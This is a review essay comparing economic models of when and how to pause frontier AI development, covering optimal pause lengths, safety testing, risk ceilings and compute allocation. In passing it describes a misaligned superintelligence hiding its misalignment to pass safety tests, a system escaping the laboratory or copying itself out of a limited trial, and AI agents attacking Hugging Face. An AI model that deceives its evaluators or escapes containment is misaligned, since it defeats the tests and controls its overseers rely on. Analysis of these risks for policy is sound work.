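The calculations so far assume that risk falls at the same rate every year. Bostrom thinks it would more likely fall fastest just after the first AGI is built (AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work). Until then, safety researchers can study only weaker systems and guess which of their methods will carry over. Afterwards, they can examine the real system, look for ways it fails and use it to help with their work. Progress then slows because researchers solve the easier problems first.

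He works through eight scenarios. In one, AGI is five years away. The risk falls by 10% a year until AGI arrives, then at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next twelve months, 10% a year for the next five years, and 2% a year after that.

If the risk starts at 50%, it falls to about 30% in the five years before AGI. If the developers then hold the system back for 3.6 months, the risk drops to 21%, and after another year it is 15%. The 1.3-year pause halves the risk that remained at AGI, while the previous five years removed only two-fifths of the starting risk. Bostrom finds that 1.3 years is the best pause in this scenario. The best pause is 3.6 months if the starting risk is 20%, and 4.5 years if it is 95%.

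Pauses of exactly 3.6 months and 1.3 years recur throughout his results because he assumes that progress slows at those points. He gives good reasons to expect a burst of progress but has no data on its size or length. If it lasted three years, the best pauses would often be longer.

If people can also speed up the work before AGI, Bostrom finds that they often should. In the same scenario with a starting risk of 20%, the best plan is to build AGI at once, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. People would then launch at a risk of about 10%, instead of launching after 5.3 years at about 8%. He sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Amodei's view that a pause in 2023 would have come too early rests on the same idea, that safety research is worth more when researchers have more capable systems to study.

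The advice to build quickly and pause late depends heavily on the assumption that all the danger comes at a single launch. Bostrom accepts that companies may instead release and connect their systems gradually, but he expects the main trade-offs to carry over. The trade-off between delay and safety probably does, but the advice about when to pause is less secure, because a system capable enough to be worth studying might also be capable of escaping from the laboratory. If half of a 20% risk arose when engineers first ran the system, a pause after that could reduce only the other ten percentage points, so people would have more reason to slow down before building it.

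A gradual transition would also bring some benefits before superintelligence arrives. If existing AI and ordinary medical research cut the death rate by a fifth, fewer people would die during the wait. For a starting risk of 20%, the best wait under the simple rule would then increase from eight months to two and a half years.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI exists today with a risk of 80%, and the best pause is 6.3 years. If nearly finished systems made the world more dangerous, perhaps by helping people make biological weapons, and the death rate doubled, the best pause would fall to 2.6 years. If doctors learned to halt ageing without superintelligence, and the death rate fell as far as he expects it to fall after a successful launch, the best pause would rise to 18 years, or nearly 34 at a lower discount rate. It would also be much longer if such treatments did not yet exist but people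 were confident of getting them within five years.

One critic complained that Bostrom models safety progress in great detail but never estimates how likely medicine is to slow ageing without superintelligence. His main results therefore treat that chance as practically zero. In another exchange, he agreed that advances in longevity medicine would lengthen the best delay, but said that progress so far had been slow. Slow progress is a reason for a low estimate, but even a small chance could matter to a 30-year-old, who has decades in which such medicine might arrive.

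### Letting safety tests decide

Waiting also gives people time to find out how dangerous a system is. In his last model, Bostrom assumes that when AGI first exists, its risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and that nobody knows which. Each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, researchers run a test, and the system fails it with a probability equal to its current risk.

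The average of the seven possibilities is 50% at the start. If the risk falls by 70% a year, the first test comes after about ten weeks, when the average has fallen to 40%. A pass lowers the average to about 24% and a failure raises it to about 64%, according to Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence. People should wait even after a pass, because the risk is still falling fast. But several passes in a row would justify an early launch, and repeated failures would justify a long delay.

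The result is a policy instead of a fixed date. In the scenario where AGI exists today and later safety progress is slow, Bostrom finds that people following the best policy would launch after an average of 1.4 years if the true initial risk was 1%, and 8.9 years if it was 99%. Testing can lengthen or shorten the wait. Where AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 10% a year until then, tests lengthen the average pause from 1.5 years to 3 and cut the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In a scenario where AGI exists today, tests shorten the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raise the average risk slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%, because people no longer hold back systems that keep passing.

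The overall gains are modest, at most about 3.6% in the model's measure of value. Bostrom attributes this partly to his assumption that the tests are infrequent and crude. They can distinguish a terrible system from one that is not obviously terrible, but they usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

He also assumes that more dangerous systems fail tests more often. Häggström, in criticizing Amodei, warns that a misaligned superintelligence would probably understand its situation well enough to hide its misalignment or intelligence. He adds that growing evidence, some of it from Anthropic, suggests that current systems are beginning to develop this awareness. If dangerous systems passed as often as safe ones, a pass would leave the estimate at 40%, and people who trusted the result would launch too early. In that case, tests would be useful only if they measured something the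 system could not fake.

As Bostrom emphasizes, the tests are worth running only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results. A company that has promised investors a release date may launch even after a failed test. Leaders may also make the opposite mistake, deciding "not today" when the planned launch date arrives and again at each new date. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has resolved to go in but balks at the cold water. To guard against both mistakes, a government could state in advance what level of risk it would accept and which test results would count as evidence that the risk is that low.

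## Weighing growth against risk in economic models

A government needs a way to calculate an acceptable risk before it can state one in advance. Economists start from what people already give up to avoid dying. If Americans value a year of life at six times what they consume in a year, that ratio limits the danger they should accept to get richer. Binder and Bostrom asked when to launch a system that might end or greatly extend people's lives, while the economists ask how much danger higher incomes would justify, whether slower progress would reduce the danger at all, and what people gain by waiting until they know more.

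### How much risk growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 working paper published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024, Charles Jones of Stanford models the trade-off between higher income and the risk of extinction. A planner's only choice is how long to run an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. If humanity survives until the planner switches the AI off, consumption stays at the level it has reached.

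Let c be consumption per person, with today's American average set at 1. A year of life is then worth:

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1

The number γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Being dead has a value of zero, and the constant ū makes being alive worth more than that. Jones chooses ū to fit American figures of about $250,000 for the value of a year of life and about $40,000 for a year's consumption, a ratio of roughly six.

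When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to the value of a year of life, so that value can rise without limit. When γ is 2, the formula becomes 7 − 1/c, so a year of life is worth 6 today and can never be worth more than 7, however much consumption grows.

Running the AI for one more year adds 10% to consumption. It also brings a 1% chance of losing lives worth six times consumption, which is a loss of 6%, so the planner should start. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to what they consume, and the planner stops when:

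value of a year of life / a year's consumption = growth rate / yearly risk of extinction

The right-hand side is 10% divided by 1%, or 10. If γ is 1, consumption has to rise 55-fold for the ratio on the left to climb from six to ten, which takes 40 years and brings the total risk of extinction to 33%. If γ is 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk is 4%. If γ is 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, at a total risk of about 2%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right-hand side is only 5, so the planner never switches the AI on for any of these values of γ.

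Jones says he made up both risk figures. Nobody can tell a yearly risk of 1% from one of 2%, but when γ is 1, that difference changes the model's result from a 40-year boom to an immediate shutdown.

In a second model, Jones's planner either adopts AI permanently, which carries a single immediate risk of extinction, or never adopts it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest risk the planner would accept.

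| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The 7.1% for infinite consumption is low because the value of a year has a ceiling. With γ at 2, infinite wealth raises that value only from 6 to 7, so even people who would otherwise stay at today's income should risk no more than one-seventh, or 14%, to get it. Ordinary growth would bring part of that gain anyway, which halves the figure to 7.1%.

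The choice of γ therefore matters more than almost any forecast of growth. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) notes that estimates of 2 or less are standard in macroeconomics, but the accepted risk changes most when γ is between 1 and 2. Economists also infer γ from how people respond to ordinary changes in income, which is little evidence of how they would value a 55-fold increase.

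Trammell has pointed out elsewhere that new products can raise this ceiling. A medieval king could not buy antibiotics at any price, so the best life he could have was worse than the best life available now. If AI led to goods that nobody can buy today, Jones's formula would undervalue growth, and a planner using it would stop too soon.

People with different incomes would also disagree about when to stop. If γ is 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at two and a half times their own consumption, and would want the AI to keep running at any yearly risk below 4%. Someone who consumes twice the average would want it shut off at any yearly risk above 0.8%. Jones draws the same contrast between rich and poor countries. This contrast assumes that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate, which is uncertain for people in poor countries.

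*Hedging the Singularity* (2026) drops that assumption. In its model, AI may greatly enlarge the economy while shrinking a household's share of it, and the household cannot insure against the loss. It can veto AI development by permanently giving up part of its consumption. Suppose AI triples the size of the economy, and the household is equally likely to keep its share or see it fall to a quarter of its former size. Its consumption then either triples or falls by 25%. If γ is 2, the household accepts the gamble. If γ is 4, it would permanently give up about 6% of its consumption to stop AI.

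This reason for a pause is unrelated to extinction. Compensating the household for its 25% loss may be a cheaper remedy, since it would take only a small part of the new output, but it is unclear whether anyone would believe a government that promised to do so.

### Why longer lives change the answer

In Jones's table, halving the death rate raises the acceptable extinction risk from 4.9% to 29% when γ is 2. Longer lives continue to add utility even when extra consumption adds very little, because the utility from consumption is bounded. Jones says lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units" because both change how long people live.

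The planner discounts the future by 1% a year and 1% of people die each year, so a steady benefit of 1 a year is worth 1/0.02, or 50. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67. A 25% chance of losing that benefit brings its expected value back to 50, so longer lives alone justify a risk of up to 25%. The extra growth raises the acceptable risk by the remaining four percentage points.

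This result depends on a simplification that overstates the benefit of AI medicine. Jones assumes the same death rate at every age, so halving it doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Real death rates roughly double with every eight years of adult age, so halving them would give a 68-year-old the death rate of a 60-year-old and add roughly eight years to a life. If AI lengthened life expectancy in Jones's model by a tenth instead of doubling it, the accepted risk would fall from 29% to about 9%. AI would have to slow ageing itself to justify the higher figure, and trials of AI-discovered drugs so far provide no evidence on whether it can.

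Jones then lets the planner care almost as much about the distant future as about the present. If AI brings infinite consumption but no medical gains, the accepted risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% when γ is 2, because more is at stake. If AI also halves the death rate, the accepted risk rises to 91%. Fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever, and a planner who barely discounts the future values the additional people.

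That seems to contradict *Astronomical Waste*, in which Bostrom argued that anyone who counts future people equally should accept enormous delays for a little more safety. The two differ because Jones's planner must take the gamble now or do without the medicine forever. A planner who could wait 20 years for a safer system would lose very little, because the discount rate is low. Jones acknowledges that he left this option out, and suggests that it may be best to delay until the risk stops falling and only then make his calculation. His percentages are limits on the risk that remains when further waiting no longer helps, so they are a poor guide to whether to pause while safety is still improving.

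### Paying for safety, and pausing for it

A planner who could spend money to reduce the risk would not have to take it as given. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones begins with the $10 million that American policymakers typically spend to save one life. At that price, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person. Spread over two decades, that is about 5% of GDP a year. In most of the cases he models, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified even if future generations are given no weight. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

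For the United States, 1% of GDP is about $318 billion a year. If the government spent that much on a programme for ten years, it would cost around $9,400 a person and break even if it lowered everyone's risk of death by about 0.09 percentage points. The same test works for a pause. On the middle estimate of AI's effect on growth, a one-year delay costs Americans about $1.8 trillion over ten years, or $5,300 each. Leaving health aside, the delay would break even if it lowered everyone's risk of death by about 0.05 percentage points.

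These thresholds are low, but Jones's conclusion depends on how much safety the money buys, and nobody has measured that. Doubling the budget of a field with few trained researchers might mostly raise their salaries. Still, Jones is confident that the right amount is far above what anyone spends now (Stanford GSB, 2026).

Tom Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024), a summary and extension of Jones's work written for effective altruists, adds a pause to the first of Jones's models. It also lets the economy grow by 2% a year without AI. This change alone cuts the length of time the planner should run AI from 37 years to 15 when γ is 1.01, because people would be getting richer anyway.

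Houlden then considers a six-month pause before running an AI that raises growth to 30% a year. He assumes that safety research during the pause lowers the yearly risk of extinction from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. When γ is close to 1, the pause can raise the value of the future by as much as 3.27%. He reports that when consumption loses value faster, the pause is slightly harmful because it delays the benefits.

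The reported harm is hard to reproduce. With γ at 2 and a discount rate of 2%, the planner would run the AI for about 2.4 years. Lowering the yearly risk from 1% to 0.9% would then reduce total risk by 0.24 percentage points and preserve roughly 0.24% of the future's value. Delaying growth by six months loses less than 0.1%, since even a doubling of consumption raises the value of a year only from 6 to 6.5, so the pause has a net benefit. A high γ makes growth less valuable, which also reduces the loss from delaying it.

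Houlden also looked for the best length of pause. His original table listed optimal pauses of 5 and 13 years in some cases and no pause in many others. In August 2025 he warned that an error in his code had kept it from finding the true optimum, and that the corrected code found more cases in which pausing was best. The original table is therefore not reliable evidence against a pause.

The result depends mainly on how fast a pause lowers the risk. Houlden's figure of a 5–10% fall in six months is roughly 10–19% a year, in the middle of the range Bostrom considered. Houlden has no more data to support his figure than Bostrom had for his. He adds that a pause is unlikely to make AI safer unless someone invests in safety research during it.

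*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (October 2026) examines when that investment should come. It concludes that, under its main assumptions, safety's share of computing power should fall relative to the share that serves customers as AI takes off, partly because less danger remains ahead. Jones, Trammell and Aschenbrenner reach nearly the opposite view, that a society should put more into safety as it grows richer. The 2026 paper traces part of the disagreement to whether further services lose value as people get more of them. Its result also assumes that a given share of computing power yields no more safety as the total grows, although the same share becomes more valuable when it serves customers. It further assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff, so any money spent on safety afterwards is wasted.

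### Whether going slower lowers the risk

Jones and Houlden assume that a world without advanced AI is safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner dispute this and, like Binder, account for the other dangers a society still faces when it stops advancing.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) bases its argument on the distinction between state risk and step risk in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. State risk accrues for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition, as the chance of nuclear war does while countries keep missiles ready to fire. Step risk comes with a particular event, such as switching on the first superintelligence. A country that lives with missiles for 40 years runs about twice the risk of one that lives with them for 20. Step risk does not build up over time in this way, so switching on a superintelligence in 2040 instead of 2030 would not double it.

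Suppose ten more generations of AI models would bring the world to lasting safety. Companies could release one generation a year and finish in ten years, or release one every two years and finish in twenty.

| Source of the risk | Total risk at one generation a year | Total risk at one every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for each year before safety | 9.5% | 18.1% |
| 1% for each generation, at any speed | 9.5% | 9.5% |
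| 1% for each generation at the faster speed, 0.5% at the slower | 9.5% | 4.9% |

Halving the speed of AI development nearly doubles the total risk if the risk accrues with time. The total stays the same if each generation of AI systems carries a fixed risk, and it roughly halves if each generation is safer when developers spend longer on it.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner model step risk as a hazard that rises with the speed of progress raised to some power. If the power is 1, as Jones implicitly assumes, speed does not affect total risk. If the power is above 1, faster progress increases total risk; the last row of the table uses a power of 2. If the power is below 1, faster progress reduces it.

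Both kinds of risk can be present at once. If dangers that already exist add a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year to the risk in the last row, the total risk is 10.4% at one generation a year. It is also 10.4% at one generation every ten years, because the world then spends a century exposed to the older dangers. The total is lowest, at 6.1%, with about one generation every three years. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may well be high. Below that rate, going slower reduces both consumption and safety.

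In the example, someone who starts from one generation a year should slow down considerably before the argument begins to favour speed. A business newsletter, 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), therefore goes too far in taking the paper as proof that pausing only prolongs exposure to danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the effect of speed on step risk ambiguous. They add that they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies, since much of the safety in their model comes from strict regulation.

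Their strongest results also concern technology as a whole. A general slowdown would delay both vaccines and engineered viruses. But a halt to training frontier models would not affect most vaccine research, so it would prolong the older dangers only to the extent that better AI would have reduced them.

How much that matters for a short pause depends on the size of the existing danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner work through a case with an illustrative 0.1% yearly chance of catastrophe, in which civilization has a 65% chance of surviving in the long run. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. By the same reasoning, a one-year delay lowers it by less than a tenth of a point, so the pause would need to reduce AI risk by only about that much to offset the loss. They cite an estimate that the chance of a natural catastrophe is below one in 870,000 a year,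 so nearly all of the existing danger must come from what people have built, and the record of those dangers is too short to estimate a rate.

Very long delays are different because the risk accumulates. If the risk of catastrophe were 0.1% a year, a world that stood still for a thousand years would have a 63% chance of catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine sending the world back to 1924 over and over. Each year might be safer than 2024, but humanity would have to survive the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century every time.

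Trammell and Aschenbrenner give two reasons for expecting progress to lead to safety. Some technologies protect people directly, and richer societies are willing to pay more for protection. Danger would then rise and later fall, as pollution has in some countries that grew rich. The second reason assumes that governments respond sensibly, and Jones's work on spending is evidence that they do not. If spending on protection should be far higher than it is now, it looks optimistic to expect societies to become cautious enough as they grow richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that slower progress could be safer if policy fails severely and for a long time.

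One of their own counterexamples comes closest to what pause advocates have in mind. In it, danger grows in proportion to technology, while protective measures improve over time at a rate that faster technology cannot change. Civilization may survive if technology advances slowly enough for the protections to stay ahead, but catastrophe becomes certain if it advances too fast.

The case for slowing down therefore depends heavily on whether AI safety improves over time or only as models become more capable. Some safety work needs more capable models, as Amodei argued when he said that a pause in 2023 would have come too early. But legislators take months to pass a law however good the models are, and inspectors take years to train. Slowing down helps more with the parts of safety that better AI cannot speed up.

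### What waiting to learn is worth

Even if a pause didn't change the danger, people might use the time to learn how large it is. The gain from delaying an irreversible choice until they know more is called option value.

Suppose a new AI system has an 80% chance of being safe. If it is safe, releasing it now is worth 100, and releasing it next year is worth 95. If it is dangerous, releasing it costs 150, and nobody can undo the damage. The expected values are:

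- release now: 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 150 = 50
- wait a year, learn the truth, and release it only if it is safe: 0.8 × 95 = 76

Waiting adds 26, even though it doesn't make the system safer. If the year brought no new information, waiting and then releasing the system would be worth only 46, and releasing it now would be better. But even a test that caught only one dangerous system in seven would justify the wait, provided it passed every safe one.

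Waiting is also worth less if people can correct the mistake. If they could withdraw a dangerous system after it had done damage worth 10, releasing now would be worth 78, slightly more than waiting. Option value therefore matters much more in arguments about human extinction than in those about a chatbot that gives bad tax advice.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study the gradual adoption of a technology while society learns about its harms. Jones summarizes their result as showing that delaying a technology with large benefits and large costs can be best if the costs are somewhat irreversible. Their case for delay therefore depends on whether some harms from AI will persist after people notice them, and whether evidence about those harms will arrive in time to act on it.

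Joshua Gans (2025) considers the case where people have to adopt AI to learn about its harms. (He is not Li Gan, the economist who models how fast to pace AI under a limit on risk.) In the example, people would then learn nothing by waiting a year, but they might learn something by releasing the system to a tenth of its users. If a limited release does a tenth of the good in the first year and a tenth of the damage, and reveals whether the system is safe, its expected value is about 73, compared with 50 for releasing the system to everyone and 46 for waiting.

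But a limited release works only if the damage stays limited. A system that could copy itself out of a small trial might do the full damage of 150, which would reduce the trial's value to about 46, no better than waiting. Starting small and watching is a sound way to learn about misuse, bias or lost jobs, but with a system that might escape human control, it could cause the disaster it was meant to detect. Researchers would have to learn about such a system from isolated tests instead, as in Bostrom's model of safety testing.

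In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo model two ways that people learn about a technology: developing it further, which is risky because they cannot reverse the development, and waiting, which makes them worse off because they are impatient. Going slowly preserves the option of stopping later if the news is bad.

Companies usually know more than the regulator does, and they want to go faster, so they have little reason to report honestly what they know. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) proposes a fixed tax on risky research combined with a hard limit on experimentation. Below the limit, the company decides whether to continue. If it becomes so pessimistic that it stops, the regulator would have wanted it to stop too, so the regulator doesn't need to ask what the company knows.

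A hard limit set in advance can turn out badly, though, because the regulator will be tempted to raise it if the evidence is reassuring, and companies that expect this may not take it seriously. Koh and Sanguanmoo propose a speed limit that adapts to the evidence. For instance, a regulator might allow a certain increase in capability each year, then allow more after good results and less after bad ones. They prove that a limit of this general type works whatever the company's preferences and however it learns, and that it is the only such rule the regulator would still want to follow when the time came to apply it.

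The proof assumes a regulator that acts for society and can enforce its limit. The regulator must also interpret the evidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that more powerful AI systems had not caused significant harm, and that building them had taught people much about their benefits and dangers. They published the paper before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. An adaptive limit should have tightened after the attack, but how much depends on whether the regulator sees it as a fault in one company's safeguards or as a sign of what more capable systems will do.

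## Comparing pauses, compute limits and risk ceilings by what they cost

A government that wants to slow AI companies down by a year could stop them from training new models, limit the chips they use for research, or cap the risk they are allowed to create. All three might delay new models equally, but the companies would do very different amounts of safety research in the meantime, and their customers would get more service under some rules than others.

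### Four ways to slow a company down

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, describes four options for the US government. The group would start with the simplest and move on to harder ones, choosing only one of the second and third.

The first option is a temporary pause on making frontier models more capable, including models that a company uses only internally. The government could require companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers. Customers would get more of today's AI and forgo only the better models, but the companies would have no chips left for safety research. The group treats this option as a stopgap.

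The second is a set of minimum shares, for example 70% of compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves 5% for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company could still use its safety share for capability research, but it would pay the whole cost and share the results with its competitors. Companies might also keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, so the group would begin with a safety share of about 5% and raise it once the rules worked.

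The third option restricts which models may help with AI research, perhaps to those that finished training at least nine months earlier. Customers could still use the newest models. The rule slows development most when AI is improving fastest, because a nine-month-old model is then furthest behind. People who doubt that AI will greatly speed up its own development could accept the rule because they would expect to lose few benefits from it.

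The fourth is a cap on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk. The AI Futures Project thinks this would be the best option if done well, because a company could comply by becoming safer instead of slower. It could withdraw a model that had misbehaved, or choose a less efficient design that people can monitor more easily. But companies would press the assessors for low estimates. A government could also use the assessments to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder to do with limits on compute.

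### Putting the options into one model

Gan's November 2026 working paper compares versions of these rules. It follows one leading company from the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering, to an AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this takes 18 months. The company's compute doubles every six months, and it uses 50% of it for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers.

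The danger of losing control of AI comes partly from running the current model and partly from each step to a stronger one, and safety knowledge, S, reduces both:

monthly hazard = (hazard of running the model + hazard of advancing) × e^(−S)

Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard. At the usual 5% share, a month of safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. More compute speeds up the learning, but with diminishing returns:

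learning speed = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety share / 5%)

In this scenario, moving every chip to safety research gives it 20 times as much compute but makes it only 2.74 times as fast, so money and chips can't quickly make up for lost time.

The company has to keep two promises. The first is a risk ceiling, a monthly hazard of at most 0.0492 for the whole industry, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. The second is a deadline, which requires the company to reach each level of capability no more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. The deadline reflects the AI Futures Project's estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped.

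Most of these numbers are judgments. The 18 months and a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed come from the AI Futures Project, which offers them only "for the sake of example". In the same example, the project supposes that a good system of risk caps could lower the chance to about 40%. Gan treats that system as equivalent to a year's pause at the start, then works out how productive safety research must be for the pause to lower the chance that much.

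### Whether a company can keep both promises

If the company had no safety knowledge, just running the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. To get under the ceiling, the company has to halve the hazard nearly six times. With every chip on safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the company needs at least 17.2 months. It has 30 months, made up of 18 months of full-speed development and the 12 that the deadline allows.

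If safety research were half as productive as assumed, the company would need more than 34 months and would have to break one of the promises. If productivity is below 17.2/30, or about 57%, of the assumed level, the company cannot keep both promises under any rule, because it cannot learn enough in time.

Above 0.57, success is possible but not certain, because the company also needs chips to build the stronger models. Gan finds one policy that works down to 0.69, in which the company puts all its compute into safety research for the first 12 months. By then it has four times as much compute, so it can repeat the full-speed path with an eighth of its chips instead of half. It spends the other seven-eighths on safety research until it finishes in month 30.

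At a productivity of 0.69, this policy leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe. Customers get nothing for 30 months, so they lose all of the first two years' AI services and 13% of the value of five years of services. The five-year loss is a small percentage only because compute keeps growing, which makes the last years far more valuable than the first. Five years of services at full speed are worth 13.65 times as much as two years, so 13% of the five-year total is nearly twice the value of the first two years.

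If safety research is as productive as assumed, the company can keep serving customers for much of the time. The policy of this type that loses the least service devotes 7.5 months entirely to safety research, then gives 21% of compute to capability research, 40% to safety and 39% to customers. It forgoes 4.1% of services over five years, but about half of those in the first two years.

The policy that gives up the least AI services leaves a risk of 8%, while the policy that gives up 13% would leave only 2% at the same productivity. If a loss of control killed everyone, the extra safety would be worth $600,000 a person at Jones's figure of $100,000 a person for each percentage point of risk avoided. Few people would give up that much safety to keep another 9% of five years of AI services.

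Full speed does worst even when only services count. If services are worth nothing after a catastrophe, a company at full speed delivers on average little more than a quarter of their potential five-year value. Of the two alternatives, the one that forgoes fewer benefits delivers about 88%, and the safer one about 85%. This comparison depends heavily on the 75% risk. It also leaves out deaths from diseases that AI might have cured, which an appraiser would have to add.

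Gan also varies some of the inputs. If development at full speed took 36 months instead of 18, the two productivity limits would fall from 0.57 and 0.69 to 0.50 and 0.59. The safer policy would then forgo 43% of services over five years, because customers would get nothing for four of those years. Assuming a full-speed risk of 5% instead of 75% leaves the limits unchanged only if the risk ceiling is lowered in the same proportion.

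The paper has not been peer reviewed, and its conclusions assume that the company obeys the rules and that assessors can measure the hazard. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, then checked the results. The arithmetic behind the 0.57 is easy to repeat, but the productivity it refers to comes from an illustrative forecast, so a regulator could not look up whether the real figure is above or below the limit.

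### Fixing the dates or fixing the risk

A limit on compute determines when new models arrive, so the models are more dangerous if safety research achieves less than expected. Under a risk ceiling, the company instead has to wait until its models are safe enough. If safety research is half as productive as assumed, a company that slows down whenever it reaches the ceiling falls 25 months behind, and at a quarter it falls 52 months behind.

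Gan compares this with the older choice in economics between controlling prices and controlling quantities. A carbon tax fixes the price a factory pays per tonne but leaves total emissions uncertain, and a cap on emissions does the reverse. Similarly, a government can't promise patients both a date for better medicine and a fixed level of risk from AI.

Each rule in the table is set to cause a one-year delay. In each of the last two columns, Gan adjusts the danger so that developing AI at full speed carries a 75% risk.

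| Rule | Customers' share of compute while it applies | Risk left at the assumed productivity | Risk left at a quarter of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | 67% | 16% | 60% |
| Pause, with research chips moved to safety | 45% | 20% | 54% |
| Pause, with all chips serving customers | 100% | 63% | 69% |
| Risk ceiling | 45% | 65% | over 99% |
| Older models for AI research | 45% | 68% | 87% |

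The two pauses delay new models equally, but the one that gives customers all the chips leaves about three times as much risk as the other. Minimum shares do best in the scenario. Under them, customers get more than the 45% of compute they have at full speed, but they wait longer for better models.

This contradicts the AI Futures Project, which prefers a risk ceiling to fixed shares. It argues that fixed shares add most of their extra time early, but that extra time is more valuable later, when the danger is greater and AI can help more with safety research. Gan's scenario assumes that a month of safety research is worth the same early or late and that its results still apply to stronger models. If safety research instead becomes more productive as the company's compute grows, the ceiling does slightly better than minimum shares.

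The ceiling also does badly because the simulated company doesn't slow down until it reaches the limit, in about month 13. A sensible company would see the limit coming and start its safety research earlier, as happens under the policies that keep both promises. The simulation also leaves out other ways to comply, such as withdrawing a dangerous model, which are the AI Futures Project's main reasons for preferring a cap.

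Still, a cap on monthly risk does not guarantee a low total. A hazard of 1% a month for five years adds up to 0.60, more than the 0.36 from 3% a month for one year. A company could obey Gan's ceiling for all 30 months and still run a total risk of up to 77%. A regulator who wants to limit the chance of catastrophe should also cap the total.

If safety research achieves nothing, a slower company just spends longer with dangerous models. Minimum shares then raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points, from 75% to about 80%. Restricting research to older models raises it by 16.8 points, because most of that delay comes near the end, when the models are most dangerous. Minimum shares would increase the risk only if safety research were almost worthless. They remain worthwhile even if it is a quarter as productive as assumed, because they still cut the risk by 15 points.

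If the chips for safety research came only from those used to serve customers, customers would get less service now but would still get better models on time. Gan estimates that this would cut the risk by 29 points in the main scenario, but would not change it if the research achieved nothing. Much of the safety gained by slowing down may therefore come from the extra research rather than the delay, and an appraiser should not count that part as a reason to delay.

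### Whether to pause early or late

A pause is worth extending for another month when the research done in that month removes more danger than the current model creates. In Gan's model, the gain from a short pause is:

value of a month = (knowledge gained × hazard still ahead) − hazard of standing still

At the start, this value is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. Nearly all the danger lies ahead, so new knowledge protects against nearly all of it, and the current model is fairly safe to keep running. The value falls as development goes on and turns negative just before month 16. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk from 75% to 15% if the research chips are moved to safety work and development then follows its usual path, and no later start lowers the risk further.

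Bostrom favours a late pause because he expects fast safety progress, such as a 70% yearly fall in risk, only once researchers have the finished system. Gan's productivity figure amounts to a 64% yearly fall from the first day, so much of their disagreement is about when fast progress begins. Bostrom also thinks leaders may have more control over when to release a finished system than over when competing companies manage to build one, which is a practical reason to pause late.

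The two models also differ on whether a company can safely hold on to a nearly finished system. In Bostrom's, the catastrophe can happen only at launch, whereas in Gan's, just running the system reached at the end of full-speed development carries a hazard of 0.60 a month. If that hazard stayed constant, a one-month pause would bring a 45% chance of catastrophe. A late pause therefore makes sense only if the company can keep the system contained while studying it.

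Gan's result changes if two further assumptions both fail. Suppose safety research becomes three times as productive by the end, and half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies by then. The best time to begin a 12-month pause is then month 9.2, which lowers the risk to 27%, compared with 30% for pausing at once. Starting at once remains best if only the productivity of research changes, and waiting two months reduces the risk by a negligible 0.03 percentage points if only the knowledge fades. Bostrom's case for a late pause would weaken if researchers could learn as quickly from earlier systems as from later ones.

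A strict risk ceiling may rule out a late pause even where pausing late is better, because full-speed development exceeds Gan's ceiling in month 13. An early pause has a larger opportunity cost because it delays every later improvement by a year. A pause in month 9 would let people use the models from the first nine months on time.

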